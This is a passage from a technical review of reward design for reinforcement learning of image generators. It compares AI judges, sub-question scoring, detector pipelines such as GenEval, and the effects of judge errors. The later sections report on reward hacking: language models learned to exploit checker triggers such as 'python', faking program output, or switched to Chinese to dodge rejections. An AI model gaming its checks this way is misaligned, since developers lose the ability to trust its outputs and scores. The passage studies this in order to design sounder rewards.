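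The difference was much smaller on DrawBench's more ordinary prompts. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, VQAScore ranked a picture that matched its prompt above a mismatched one 82% of the time, and the Davidsonian method did so 79% of the time.

Newer judges give the opposite result. *NEGT2IBENCH* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that say what a picture must not show, such as "a non-wooden bench", along with ordinary requirements. People answered a yes-or-no question about each object and each statement for 600 generated pictures, and a picture counted as correct only if every element was right. Eight judges then did the same task in three ways: with one question about the whole prompt, with separate questions in positive wording ("is the bench wooden?", where the right answer is no), and with separate questions that kept the negation ("is the bench non-wooden?"). The table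 shows agreement with people for five of the judges, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Whole prompt | Separate, positive wording | Separate, negated wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.2 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48.2 | 69.7 | 54.1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 48.4 | 69.5 | 52.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.3 | 69.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.2 | 52.8 | 44.3 |

All eight judges did better with separate questions, gaining 8 to 35 points when the questions were worded positively. But much of that gain came from removing the negation. When the questions kept the negation, as the whole prompt did, the gain was 2 to 18 points. For Qwen3-VL-8B, splitting the prompt added 6 points, and rewording the questions positively added another 16. The comparison also somewhat favours separate questions, because people had labelled the pictures by answering the same positively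 worded questions.

GRPO depends on differences within a group, so the ranking of pictures matters, and more accurate verdicts on each picture don't always improve it. Elfatairy and colleagues also measured how well each judge's continuous score ordered the pictures. For Qwen3-VL-8B, splitting improved this rank agreement from 46 to 61. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it went from 45 to 44, even though the judge's verdicts became much more accurate.

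Wording could also affect which mistakes a policy can exploit. A judge that tends to answer yes will wrongly accept a wooden bench if the question is "is the bench non-wooden?" but wrongly reject a metal one if the question is "is the bench wooden?" For the cube and sphere, the right answer to every question is yes, so the same tendency favours swapped pictures. Huang and colleagues asked BAGEL whether a picture of a hand holding scissors matched its prompt, and it answered yes. When they told it that the picture contained mistakes, it identified a shadow in the wrong place. A judge told to look for mistakes may also report them in correct pictures, however, so this wording would need testing on both correct and incorrect pictures.

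### Training on the answers

The table below shows what happened when developers trained generators on such questions. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the untrained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 80% on GenEval in one study and 66% in another.

| System and generator | Test | Untrained | Whole-image reward | Sub-question reward | Same judge for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
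| AlphaGRPO, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 79.8% | 82.9% | 86.0% | Yes |
| AlphaGRPO, BAGEL | GenEval | 84.0% | 81.7% | 85.1% | Yes |
| OmniVerifier-C1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 66% | 68% | 77% | No |
| OmniVerifier-C1, FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 68% | 70% | 79% | No |
| AutoRubric-T2I, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | TIIF, short prompts | 65.3% | 68.8% | 71.6% | No |
| CompAlign, Stable Diffusion 2 | CompAlign | 46.3% | not tested | 53.1% | |
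| LatentUM | GenEval | 85% | not tested | 87% | |

AlphaGRPO offers the cleanest comparison between overall marks and sub-questions. Its judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, either gave each picture an overall mark from 0 to 10 or answered questions that a language model had written from the prompt. Where possible, the questions are about visible evidence, so "is the coffee hot?" becomes "is there steam rising from the cup?" In a pilot test, Huang and colleagues used two pictures, only one of which matched the prompt "a tree in front partially hides a bench behind it". The judge gave both the same overall mark, but its probability of answering "yes" to "does the tree partially hide the bench?" was 0.59 for the wrong picture and 0.91 for the right one.

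Training with sub-questions gave both generators GenEval scores about 3 points higher than training with overall marks, but the sub-question reward also used probabilities instead of marks and included questions about visual quality. Further experiments on BAGEL help separate these effects. With yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities, BAGEL scored 84.0% on GenEval, which was above the 81.7% from overall marks but no better than the untrained model. Removing the quality questions barely changed the GenEval score. Splitting the judgment into sub-questions therefore seems to help, but mostly by avoiding the harm that overall marks did to BAGEL.

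A comparison with VQAScore's single yes-or-no question is missing. That question also yields a probability and may separate the two pictures of the bench just as well. CompGen, the scene-graph method, comes closer to making that comparison. In its experiments, training on separate questions beat training on one overall answer from the same judge by about 5 points.

The largest gains on binding come from OmniVerifier-C1. On GenEval prompts that give two objects different colours, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium went from 45% to 63% with the sub-question judge, but only to 47% with a judge that gave one true-or-false verdict. FLUX.1-dev went from 58% to 71% with the sub-question judge and to 59% with the single-verdict judge. Both judges started as Qwen3-VL-8B, but Liu and colleagues trained them differently, so the use of sub-questions isn't the only difference.

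That training raised the judge's accuracy on 200 human-labeled sub-questions from 67%, for the original Qwen3-VL-8B, to 94%. If those rates applied to the five questions about the cube and sphere, and errors were independent, the original judge would pass 14% of correct pictures and 3% of swapped ones. The trained judge would pass 73% and 0.3%. The training drew on stronger models, since Seed1.8 supplied the example decompositions and GPT-5 helped filter the data. So the policy's gains don't show what a weak judge can do by answering simple questions without such help.

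The gains may also come more from partial credit than from better judgment. On ViVerBench, a broad test of judging skill, the sub-question judge scored 68.4% and the best true-or-false judge 67.2%. A gap of about one point seems too small to explain a 9-point difference in the trained generators. But a true-or-false reward gives every flawed picture in a group the same score, while a reward based on the share of sub-questions satisfied usually gives them different scores. This would fit Razin and colleagues' finding that a policy trains slowly when its judge's scores barely differ.

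Ties also explain most of a large gain reported in *AutoRubric-T2I*. This method learns one set of general rules for all prompts, instead of splitting each prompt, from 256 pairs of pictures that people had compared. Gemini 3 Flash proposes rules that might explain people's choices, and a regression keeps the most useful ones and gives each a weight. The reward is the weighted sum, over the rules, of the judge's probability of "yes". Qwen3-VL-8B picked the preferred picture in 26.5% of pairs when it gave each picture one overall score, and in 62.5% when it used the learned rules. But the overall scores were often tied, and counting each tie as half right raises the first figure to 58.0%. The remaining 4.5 points come partly from the human choices used to select and weight the rules.

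In training, the rules beat HPSv3 and PickScore, which use different judges. The judge must also still apply a general rule about attributes to the whole prompt, so the method breaks down the criteria for a good picture but not the scene itself.

CompAlign provides little evidence about binding. Its training pictures came from DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, both much stronger than the generators it trained, so the gains may partly reflect imitation of better pictures. The gains were smallest for colour. On prompts for coloured objects, Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 35% to 31% and Stable Diffusion 2 rose from 40% to 42%, while they gained 9 and 12 points on prompts about texture. Wan and Chang also noticed that some of the highest-scoring generators drew a turtle and a desk in what looked like two separate pictures side by side. Such a picture gets a "yes" to each question about an object,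 and none of the questions covers whether the objects share a scene.

In LatentUM, one branch of the model generates pictures and a second branch, which stays frozen during training, judges them by answering multiple-choice questions such as "What color is the teddy bear in the image?" with ten colours to choose from. This format removes the tendency to say yes, but it doesn't ensure that the judge binds each colour to the right object. A judge that detected red and blue without knowing which object was which colour would give red and blue a probability of 0.5 each. Multiplying the probabilities of the right answers to the two colour questions would then give 0.25 for both the correct picture and one with the colours swapped.

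The results differ by skill. On GenEval, Jin and colleagues report that training on the model's own answers raised counting from 72% to 85% and position from 83% to 89%. On prompts that give two objects different colours, the score went from 73% to 71%, a drop too small to mean much but clearly not a gain. When an external reward based on GenEval's own scoring method replaced the model's answers, the colour score reached 81%. Jin and colleagues think the overall gap between the two versions mostly reflects errors in GenEval's detector, which marks some correct pictures as wrong. They cite GenEval2, which uses a vision-language model for grading, where the self-trained version improved from 21% to 31% on the stricter of two scores. The externally rewarded version also had the advantage of being trained on GenEval's scoring method. But colour binding may also have failed to improve because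 the generating branch started as a copy of the judging branch. The two may make the same binding mistakes, and asking the same judge more questions would not expose them.

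## The view that detectors and other tools can stand in for the judge

To answer "Is the cube red?", a judge has to find the cube and ignore the sphere. In the fourth view, an object detector, which is a network that draws a labelled box around each thing it recognises, finds the cube instead. A second model is given only the inside of that box and names the colour, and ordinary code compares the positions of the boxes.

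### How cropping turns binding into recognition

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, built the best-known pipeline of this kind, which scores the GenEval benchmark:

1. Mask2Former, a detector that learned from everyday photographs, searches for the objects in the prompt. For each one it returns a box and a mask, which marks the object's pixels.
2. The program crops the picture to one object's box and paints everything outside the mask grey.
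3. CLIP compares the crop with captions for ten colours, such as "a photo of a red car", and the closest caption decides the colour.
4. The program compares the centres of the boxes to decide which object is above, below, left or right of the other.
5. The picture passes only if it meets every requirement.

With *x* for the centre of a box and *w* for its width, object B is to the right of object A if

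$$x_B > x_A + 0.1\,(w_A + w_B)$$

Suppose the three example pictures are 100 units wide, with boxes 30 units wide centred at 25 and 75. The margin is then 6 units.

| Check | Correct | Swapped | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found | Cube, sphere | Cube, sphere | Cube |
| Colour of the cube's crop | Red | Blue | Red |
| Colour of the sphere's crop | Blue | Red | None |
| Sphere right of cube (75 > 25 + 6) | Yes | Yes | Not testable |
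| Verdict | Pass | Fail | Fail |

The crop of the swapped picture's cube contains blue and no red, so CLIP only has to recognise a colour. The program does the binding, because it applies the shape test and the colour test to the same box *b*:

$$\exists\, b, b':\ \text{Cube}(b) \land \text{Red}(b) \land \text{Sphere}(b') \land \text{Blue}(b') \land x_b < x_{b'}$$

Separate questions about the whole picture can't guarantee this.

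Ghosh and colleagues tested how much the cropping matters by measuring the pipeline's agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. On prompts for two objects in different colours, kappa was 0.01 when CLIP saw the whole picture, 0.33 with cropping, and 0.49 with cropping and a grey background. Kappa between two people was 0.65. On prompts for a single coloured object, the same steps raised kappa only from 0.32 to 0.45, as expected if they help mainly by removing the other object.

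However, a larger CLIP model that scored the whole prompt reached 0.47 on the two-colour prompts after Ghosh and colleagues tuned its pass mark. It probably did so by detecting missing objects and colours, which were common in pictures from 2023. The study supports the mechanism but doesn't show a large advantage on swaps.

The advantage should be large on swaps if the detector and CLIP are both accurate. If the detector finds each object 95% of the time and CLIP names the colour of 95% of crops correctly, a correct picture passes the object and colour checks 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time. A picture with the colours swapped passes at most 0.95² × 0.05² = 0.2% of the time. Multiplying these rates is safer here than it was for sub-questions, because the two colour decisions use different pixels.

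### Where the pipeline fails

Cropping helps only if the crop contains one object. When the sphere stands partly in front of the cube, the cube's box includes some of the sphere, so the verdict depends on an accurate mask. Ghosh and colleagues found that masks sometimes include the holes in an object, so the colour seen through the holes counts as the object's own. The detector also tends to merge overlapping objects of the same type into one box.

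Overlap can also make the arithmetic give the wrong answer. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a suitcase under a table. Seen from the side, a table 75 cm high has its centre 37.5 cm above the floor, and a 55 cm suitcase beneath it has its centre at 27.5 cm. The vertical version of the rule requires the centres to differ by more than 0.1 × (75 + 55) = 13 cm, but they differ by only 10 cm, so a correct picture fails.

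Bounding boxes are not enough to check relations such as holding or wearing. A person holding an umbrella and a person standing behind one can have the same two boxes. A crop around both would show the hand, but if it also shows a second person, the model has to work out who is holding what, which again requires binding. GenEval avoids the problem by testing only above, below, left and right.

The detector also recognizes only 80 object types, which don't include "cube" or "sphere", so the running example would need an open-vocabulary detector, which accepts any object name. Mask2Former can count people but not their fingers, and it often fails on clip art.

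### Agreement with people, in 2023 and since

In a 2023 test on 1,200 pictures, GenEval agreed with people 83% of the time, while people agreed with each other 88% of the time. Generators have changed since then, but GenEval still uses the same detector. Kamath and colleagues collected over 23,000 human judgments of pictures from eight generators, four of which appear below.

| Generator | GenEval's score | People's score |
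|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| BAGEL | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval ranks BAGEL above Gemini, but people rank Gemini higher. Kamath and colleagues attribute the growing gap between GenEval's scores and people's to pictures that no longer resemble the detector's training photographs. Those photographs usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people, and the detector missed a table that BAGEL drew differently. Some of the gap is older, though, since GenEval gave the best generator in the 2023 study 61%, while people gave it 72%.

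*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) examines GenEval's rejections of pictures from its own system, which redraws or edits a picture until it passes a set of tool-based checks. GenEval rejected 227 of the system's pictures, and GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, judged that 190 of these matched the prompt. On prompts for two coloured objects, GenEval rejected 90 of 400 pictures, and GPT-5.5 accepted 75 of the 90. If GPT-5.5 was right about those 75 and the 310 pictures that passed were all correct, GenEval rejected about one correct picture in five.

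That estimate relies on a vision-language model, which may itself overlook swapped colours. The audit also covered only rejections, so it does not measure the false positive rate, which matters more for training.

GenEval 2, the replacement that Kamath and colleagues propose, uses Qwen3-VL-8B instead of a detector. The model answers one question about each object, count, attribute and relation, and the score is the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the right answers. This score ranks a random correct picture above a random incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore, which uses a single question.

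GenEval 2, the successor to the best-known detector benchmark, uses sub-questions instead of tools. VQAScore agreed less well with people on generators released after its judge, and the sub-question score showed the same drift to a smaller degree. The sub-question score is also too generous to whole prompts, giving Gemini 44.6% where people gave it 31.0%. Developers have already begun to train on this kind of prompt. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) uses 20,000 of them, made from GenEval 2's templates.

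### Training on a detector's verdicts

The main evidence that a detector can train a policy comes from Flow-GRPO. Liu and colleagues based the reward on GenEval's checks but added partial credit. For counting, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{drawn}} - N_{\text{requested}}|}{N_{\text{requested}}}$$

so three giraffes instead of four earn 0.75. For colours and positions, a picture earns part of the reward for the right number of objects and the rest if the colours or positions are right too. A swapped picture therefore always scores below a correct one, provided the detector and CLIP make no mistake.

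Training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63% to 95%. Its score rose from 24% to 99% on position, from 50% to 95% on counting, and from 52% to 86% on two-colour prompts. Liu and colleagues kept the test prompts, and versions of them with the objects in reverse order, out of training.

The same pipeline supplied both the reward and the test score, so part of the gain could come from pictures that are merely easier for the detector to recognise. In Kamath and colleagues' figures, GenEval scored two models closely related to this generator 5 and 7 points lower than people did. If Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium started with a similar gap, closing it would explain roughly 5 to 7 of the 32 points gained. Pictures that the pipeline wrongly accepted could explain more of the gain, which would fit Bhatnagar's finding that people gave the trained model a smaller lead than a detector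 did.

The skill extended beyond the training objects. On 20 object types the policy had not trained on, two-colour accuracy rose from 47% to 77% and position accuracy from 26% to 84%. On T2I-CompBench++, which has different objects and relations, the score for flat spatial relations rose from 0.29 to 0.54, but the colour score rose only from 0.80 to 0.84 and the texture score fell slightly.

A policy can also reach the same GenEval score while producing much worse pictures. When trained without the KL penalty, the policy still scored 95%, but an automatic quality rating fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, the rating was 4.01.

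*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that later methods have raised the GenEval score to 97%. In *BLIP3o-NEXT*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2025) trained a different kind of generator on the same reward and reached 91%. Their model was weakest on two-colour prompts, at 79%, as was Liu and colleagues' model. GPT-5.5 also overturned the most rejections in this category, so noise in the colour check may be impairing training, lowering the measured score, or both. Chen and colleagues conclude that the hard part of reinforcement learning for images is designing the reward, not the algorithm.

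### Adding tools to a judge

GenEval's checks work only on prompts written to a template. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialReward*, extend the approach to ordinary prompts by combining tools with a vision-language model:

1. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B turns the prompt into a list of what the picture must and must not contain. It learned this from about 100,000 examples with prompts written by GPT-4o.
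2. Open-vocabulary detectors find the objects. CLIP classifies the colours of the crops, and other models estimate depth and orientation and read any text.
3. Qwen2.5-VL receives the boxes and the results of these checks, reasons about each spatial relation step by step, and gives it a score.
4. The reward is the sum of the scores for required content minus the sum for forbidden content.

Zhou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with several rewards, using the same prompts and settings for each. Their own benchmark, SpatRelBench, adds orientation, depth and text placement.

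| Reward | GenEval | Two colours | Position | SpatRelBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 67% | 58% | 28% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL alone | 61% | 55% | 24% | 26% |
| ImageReward | 80% | 77% | 70% | 30% |
| UnifiedReward | 89% | 78% | 81% | 33% |
| SpatialReward | 95% | 91% | 98% | 42% |

Training with Qwen2.5-VL as the only judge made the policy slightly worse at binding colours, but training with it as one part of SpatialReward made the policy much better. Removing the detectors from SpatialReward lowered the GenEval score from 95% to 70%. Removing the step-by-step reasoning lowered the GenEval score by only one point, but it lowered the score by nine on SpatRelBench, where the model has to distinguish relations such as "above" and "inside". Subtracting points for forbidden content raised the GenEval score by about five points.

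These figures favour SpatialReward somewhat, because GenEval also uses a detector and CLIP on crops, so the reward and the test are likely to share mistakes. SpatialReward's lead was much smaller in a comparison with people on 500 pictures, where it gave the right verdict 79% of the time and the best of the other reward models 74%. Improvement is also possible without detectors, as UnifiedReward, a reward model built on a vision-language model, reached 89% on GenEval.

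The ImageReward row is surprising because training on ImageReward raised the policy's position score from 28% to 70%, even though ImageReward scored near chance on the position test that Su and colleagues used. The policy also drew two objects more reliably, but that score rose only from 79% to 92%, too little to explain the gain in position. ImageReward may be better at these prompts than at that test, as it matched people's verdicts on 70% of the 500 pictures.

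Mun and colleagues compared tools with a model judge in EPIC, without any training. EPIC checks pictures with detectors, depth estimates and crops, and it scored 71.5% on GenEval 2. When they replaced these tools with a multimodal language model, the score fell to 63.7%. That version also stopped after about 6 rounds of drawing or editing instead of 14, probably because the model accepted wrong pictures.

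The tools had the opposite fault of rejecting too much. In an audit of 1,000 of their decisions, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 91.7% of the acceptances, but the tools had accepted only 61.8% of the requirements that GPT-5.6 Sol considered met. For actions and roles, such as who is chasing whom, the figures were 80.9% and 36.7%, even though a multimodal model made some of those decisions. EPIC also left some requirements off its list when reading prompts, so the tools could not check them. The list was complete for 98% of GenEval 2's template prompts but only 74% of the more varied prompts in DrawBench.

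### When the judge finds the evidence itself

A judge can also improve without a separate detector. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, wrote 801 very hard prompts, such as one for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge, is unreliable if asked directly whether a picture satisfies this. The GenOlympiad pipeline breaks the task up:

1. Gemini locates each die, and the pipeline draws the boxes on the picture.
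2. Gemini checks whether each box really contains a die. If not, it tries again, up to a limit.
3. The pipeline records the position of each box and the number on each die.
4. A fixed script counts the dice, adds up the numbers and decides.

For other prompts the pipeline draws lines instead, for example to extend a compass needle and see whether it meets the sun.

Hu and colleagues compared the verdicts with the majority answer of three people on 117 questions that needed such evidence. Gemini agreed with people on 80 of them (68.4%) when asked directly and on 107 (91.5%) with the located evidence. Many of these questions involve counting or geometry, so the result doesn't measure colour binding alone. But it shows that a judge can, in small steps, correctly answer questions it gets wrong when asked directly.

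Nobody appears to have trained a policy on this procedure, and doing so would be difficult. It needs about 60 model readings per picture, or over 1,400 for one group of 24. It also gives no verdict when it can't locate the evidence, which happens more often with weaker generators. Scoring those pictures zero during training would push the policy away from crowded scenes, and leaving them out would give it no feedback on the scenes where it most needs feedback.

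### Whether the supervisor is still weak

The policy receives only a score, so its supervisor is everything that produces the score. A judge with a detector is therefore a stronger supervisor than the judge alone. So Flow-GRPO's success is not a counterexample to the ceiling argument, because its reward does separate correct pictures from swapped ones. The detector, Mask2Former, also adds supervision from the people who outlined and named the objects in its training photographs.

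GenOlympiad is harder to classify, because Gemini both located the evidence and judged it. The procedure around the model changed, but its weights did not. This is a case of a weak judge producing strong supervision only if the supervisor is defined as the model alone. If the definition includes the whole procedure, the judge was never as weak as its direct answers suggested.

No single part of GenEval's pipeline can bind colours to objects. CLIP fails at it, the detector ignores colour, and the arithmetic uses only coordinates. The binding comes from a human-written rule that the same box must pass both the object test and the colour test. A judge that fails at compositional reasoning can therefore help to train a policy that succeeds at it, if a developer supplies the composition. The developer has to do this for each type of requirement, and while "left of" takes one line of code, "holding"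 has no comparably simple solution.

Using these tools makes the test of whether a policy can exceed its supervisor stricter. A policy trained on GenEval's verdicts would pass only if it were right where the whole pipeline is wrong, for example on a suitcase under a table. Doing better than CLIP on swapped colours would not be enough, because CLIP is only part of the pipeline that supervised it. If scenes are rendered from a known layout, an exact program can replace even the detector, and the policy then has no weak supervisor to exceed.

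## Whether the judge's errors are random or systematic

The argument that a judge limits the policy it trains assumes that the judge makes the same mistake on every swapped picture. If its mistakes were random, they would largely cancel out over thousands of pictures, and the policy could become far more accurate than the judge. Much of the disagreement between the views is about which kind of mistake a judge makes.

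Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. With random errors, the judge is equally likely to accept any wrong output and equally likely to reject any right one, so its error rates stay the same throughout training. A systematic error depends on a property of the prompt or output, such as a keyword in an answer or swapped colours in a picture. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that property, so the judge's error rates can change during training even if the judge does not.

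### What random errors do in theory

Youden's J is the share of right outputs that the judge accepts (the true positive rate, TPR) minus the share of wrong outputs that it accepts (the false positive rate, FPR). It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what GRPO does when the judge's errors are random. They had language models in mind, but the argument assumes only that each output is right or wrong and that the judge scores it 1 or 0. Let *p* be the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong.

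1. The average score is *q* = TPR(1 − *p*) + FPR·*p*, which simplifies to TPR − *Jp*.
2. The standard deviation of the scores is σ = √(*q*(1 − *q*)).
3. Once GRPO has turned the scores into advantages, a right output has an average advantage of *Jp*/σ, and a wrong one has −*J*(1 − *p*)/σ. The gap between them is *J*/σ.
4. Suppose a single number *z* sets the policy's preference for wrong outputs, with *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). The average update lowers *z* by *p*(1 − *p*) times this gap, multiplied by the learning rate η. A small change in *z* in turn changes *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much.

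Putting these together gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except *J* is positive as long as the policy produces both right and wrong outputs, so the sign of *J* decides what happens:

- If *J* is positive, wrong outputs die out.
- If *J* is zero, their share has no tendency to rise or fall.
- If *J* is negative, they take over.

Random errors therefore slow the policy's learning but don't change the accuracy it eventually reaches, provided *J* is positive. When half the outputs are wrong, a judge that gives the right verdict 75% of the time trains the policy half as fast as a perfect judge would. With enough training, the policy would still approach 100% accuracy.

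A policy that never produces a right output can't start learning, because *p* is then 1 and the right-hand side is zero. A perfect judge gives all the policy's outputs the same score, so every advantage is zero. A noisy judge accepts some outputs by accident, but the resulting score differences only separate wrong outputs from each other. Learning also slows when all the outputs in a group are right, because their advantages are zero too. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of a language model's outputs with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training with an exact checker, as more groups became entirely right.

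This barrier is less strict for image generators than it sounds. A success rate can be too low to notice without being zero. Bhatnagar found 20 prompts that the trained generator solved but the untrained one failed in all 128 tries. Given 1,024 tries, the untrained generator solved half of them. The equation also treats each prompt separately, but a generator can get better at one prompt by learning from others, as Zhang and Liu's did with spatial relations.

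### Random errors in experiments

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They graded each program with unit tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Problems solved after training |
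|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of *J*. Training stopped after 1,410 updates, so it is unknown whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the exact one.

The equation can also explain why the two judges with a *J* of 0.3 gave different results. At the start, about 87% of the programs were wrong. A judge that accepts 70% of the wrong programs produces scores with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.44, compared with 0.19 for a judge that rejects all the wrong programs but also 70% of the right ones. The advantage gap is *J*/σ, so learning starts more than twice as fast with the second judge. This fits the robot experiments by Gumbsch and colleagues, in which false acceptances did more harm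 than missed successes.

A drift penalty prevents wrong outputs from disappearing completely and makes their final share depend on *J*. In the idealised optimum, a judge with random errors multiplies the odds of a right output by exp(*J*/β), while a perfect judge multiplies them by exp(1/β). With *J* at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a policy that starts at 30% correct still reaches 98%, so a weak penalty reduces final accuracy only slightly.

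In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) measured how much random noise a larger model, Qwen3 8B, could tolerate. The model trained on short Python problems with three unit tests each, and its score was roughly the share of tests passed. With exact tests, the score rose from 0.487 to an average of 0.890 late in training. In the main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for a group of attempts. The late score stayed within one percentage point of 0.890 at every inversion rate they tried up to 20%.

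The difference in performance at 20% noise is smaller than its uncertainty. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, and the validation set had only 90 problems. At 40% noise, performance dropped substantially.

This is also a mild kind of noise. Inverting a whole group's scores reverses all its advantages and leaves their sizes unchanged. If this happens with probability *f*, the average advantage is

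$$\mathbb{E}[A'] = (1-f)A - fA = (1-2f)A$$

At 20% noise, the updates still point in the right direction on average, at 60% of their full strength. Errors on individual attempts can instead scramble the ranking within a group. With exact tests, the best score during training was 0.900. With 10% noise, it was 0.891 when Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups, 0.864 when they inverted all the test results of individual attempts, and 0.854 when they inverted individual test results. The last two figures come from only two runs each, but a judge whose errors occur separately on each picture resembles those conditions more than it resembles the main experiment.

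Real judges may fall anywhere between these patterns. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier models of noisy verdicts, including the one by Rad and colleagues, treat errors as independent.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. In a single run each, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the policy's score peaked early and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Yet both judges recognised over 90% of the tests that passed. The exact cause is unclear from these runs, but a policy that had learned to trigger the smaller judge's errors would produce this pattern.

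### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues studied such errors by adding them to an exact checker. They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows how often a single answer was right after training. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B was right 20.6% of the time and OLMo3-7B 16.2% of the time, at the sampling setting used in training.

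| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
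| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, training is slower but ends near the same level, though counting OLMo's 80.0% as a delay is somewhat generous. In a plateau, accuracy rises but stops too low, and in a collapse it falls. Three repeats of the main experiments gave the same pattern, as did runs with a 32-billion-parameter model.

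Systematic rejections did surprisingly little harm, because the models could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every right answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. An image judge that wrongly rejected overlapping objects might similarly lead a generator to draw them further apart, which would reduce variety but not correctness. But if a judge rejected every picture for some type of prompt, the generator could not learn to avoid the rejections.

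The plateau with near-miss answers occurred because the checker accepted almost every wrong answer after about 50 updates. Almost every answer then got the same score, which left little to learn from.

The two keywords show that the behaviour accompanying an error can matter more than the error rate. A model that opened with "Certainly" went on to work through the sum as usual. A model that used "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the output. To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger *t*:

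$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[A^* \mid \text{the output contains } t\big]$$

Here *A*\* is the advantage an output would have if an exact checker graded it, and *C* is the average of *A*\* over the outputs that contain the trigger. *C* is positive if outputs with the trigger are right more often than the model's other attempts, and negative if they are right less often.

They then tried about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. Phrases with a negative *C* were harmful mainly when they were already common in the model's answers. "To the result" started out in 12.1% of answers with a *C* of 0.27, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common, at 12.8%, but had a *C* of −0.13, and accuracy fell to 2% as the model repeated its instructions over and over. "Let me verify" had a similarly negative *C* but started out in only 5.9% of answers, and the model stopped using it and reached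 89% accuracy.

A lower error rate at the start doesn't guarantee a better result. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at first, but both models ended up worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides. A one-sided error probably pushes every estimate in the same direction.

A trigger did less damage if it worked only some of the time. When the judge accepted "python" 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but accuracy no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped using the trigger and learned almost normally, since trying to solve the problem could now earn more reward than using the trigger.

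Some natural errors are equally hard to exploit. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of leaky unit tests, 8.8% of rewarded programs were false positives, and an audit confirmed that about half of these were wrong. But the policy did not learn to produce more such programs. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of unreliable verifiers, add that accuracy on new problems did not suffer. They conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. They also find that no existing theory covers exploitable errors the way Rad and colleagues' equation covers random ones.

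### Occasional exact checks

Egashira and colleagues then replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Where training had plateaued, using the exact checker for one update in ten was enough that the remaining errors mostly just delayed learning. With the "python" trigger, this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact checker at every second update.

The exact checks mostly didn't remove the trigger. The models learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty checker accepted everything they wrote. Its scores were then all the same, so nearly all the learning came from the updates that used the exact checker.

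A judge that scores correct and swapped pictures equally should be closer to the plateau case, because its scores don't counteract what the model learns about binding from exact checks. A few exact checks might then help a lot. If the judge prefers swapped pictures, its scores would counteract the exact checks, and a developer would need many more of them.

### A judge that overlooks swaps

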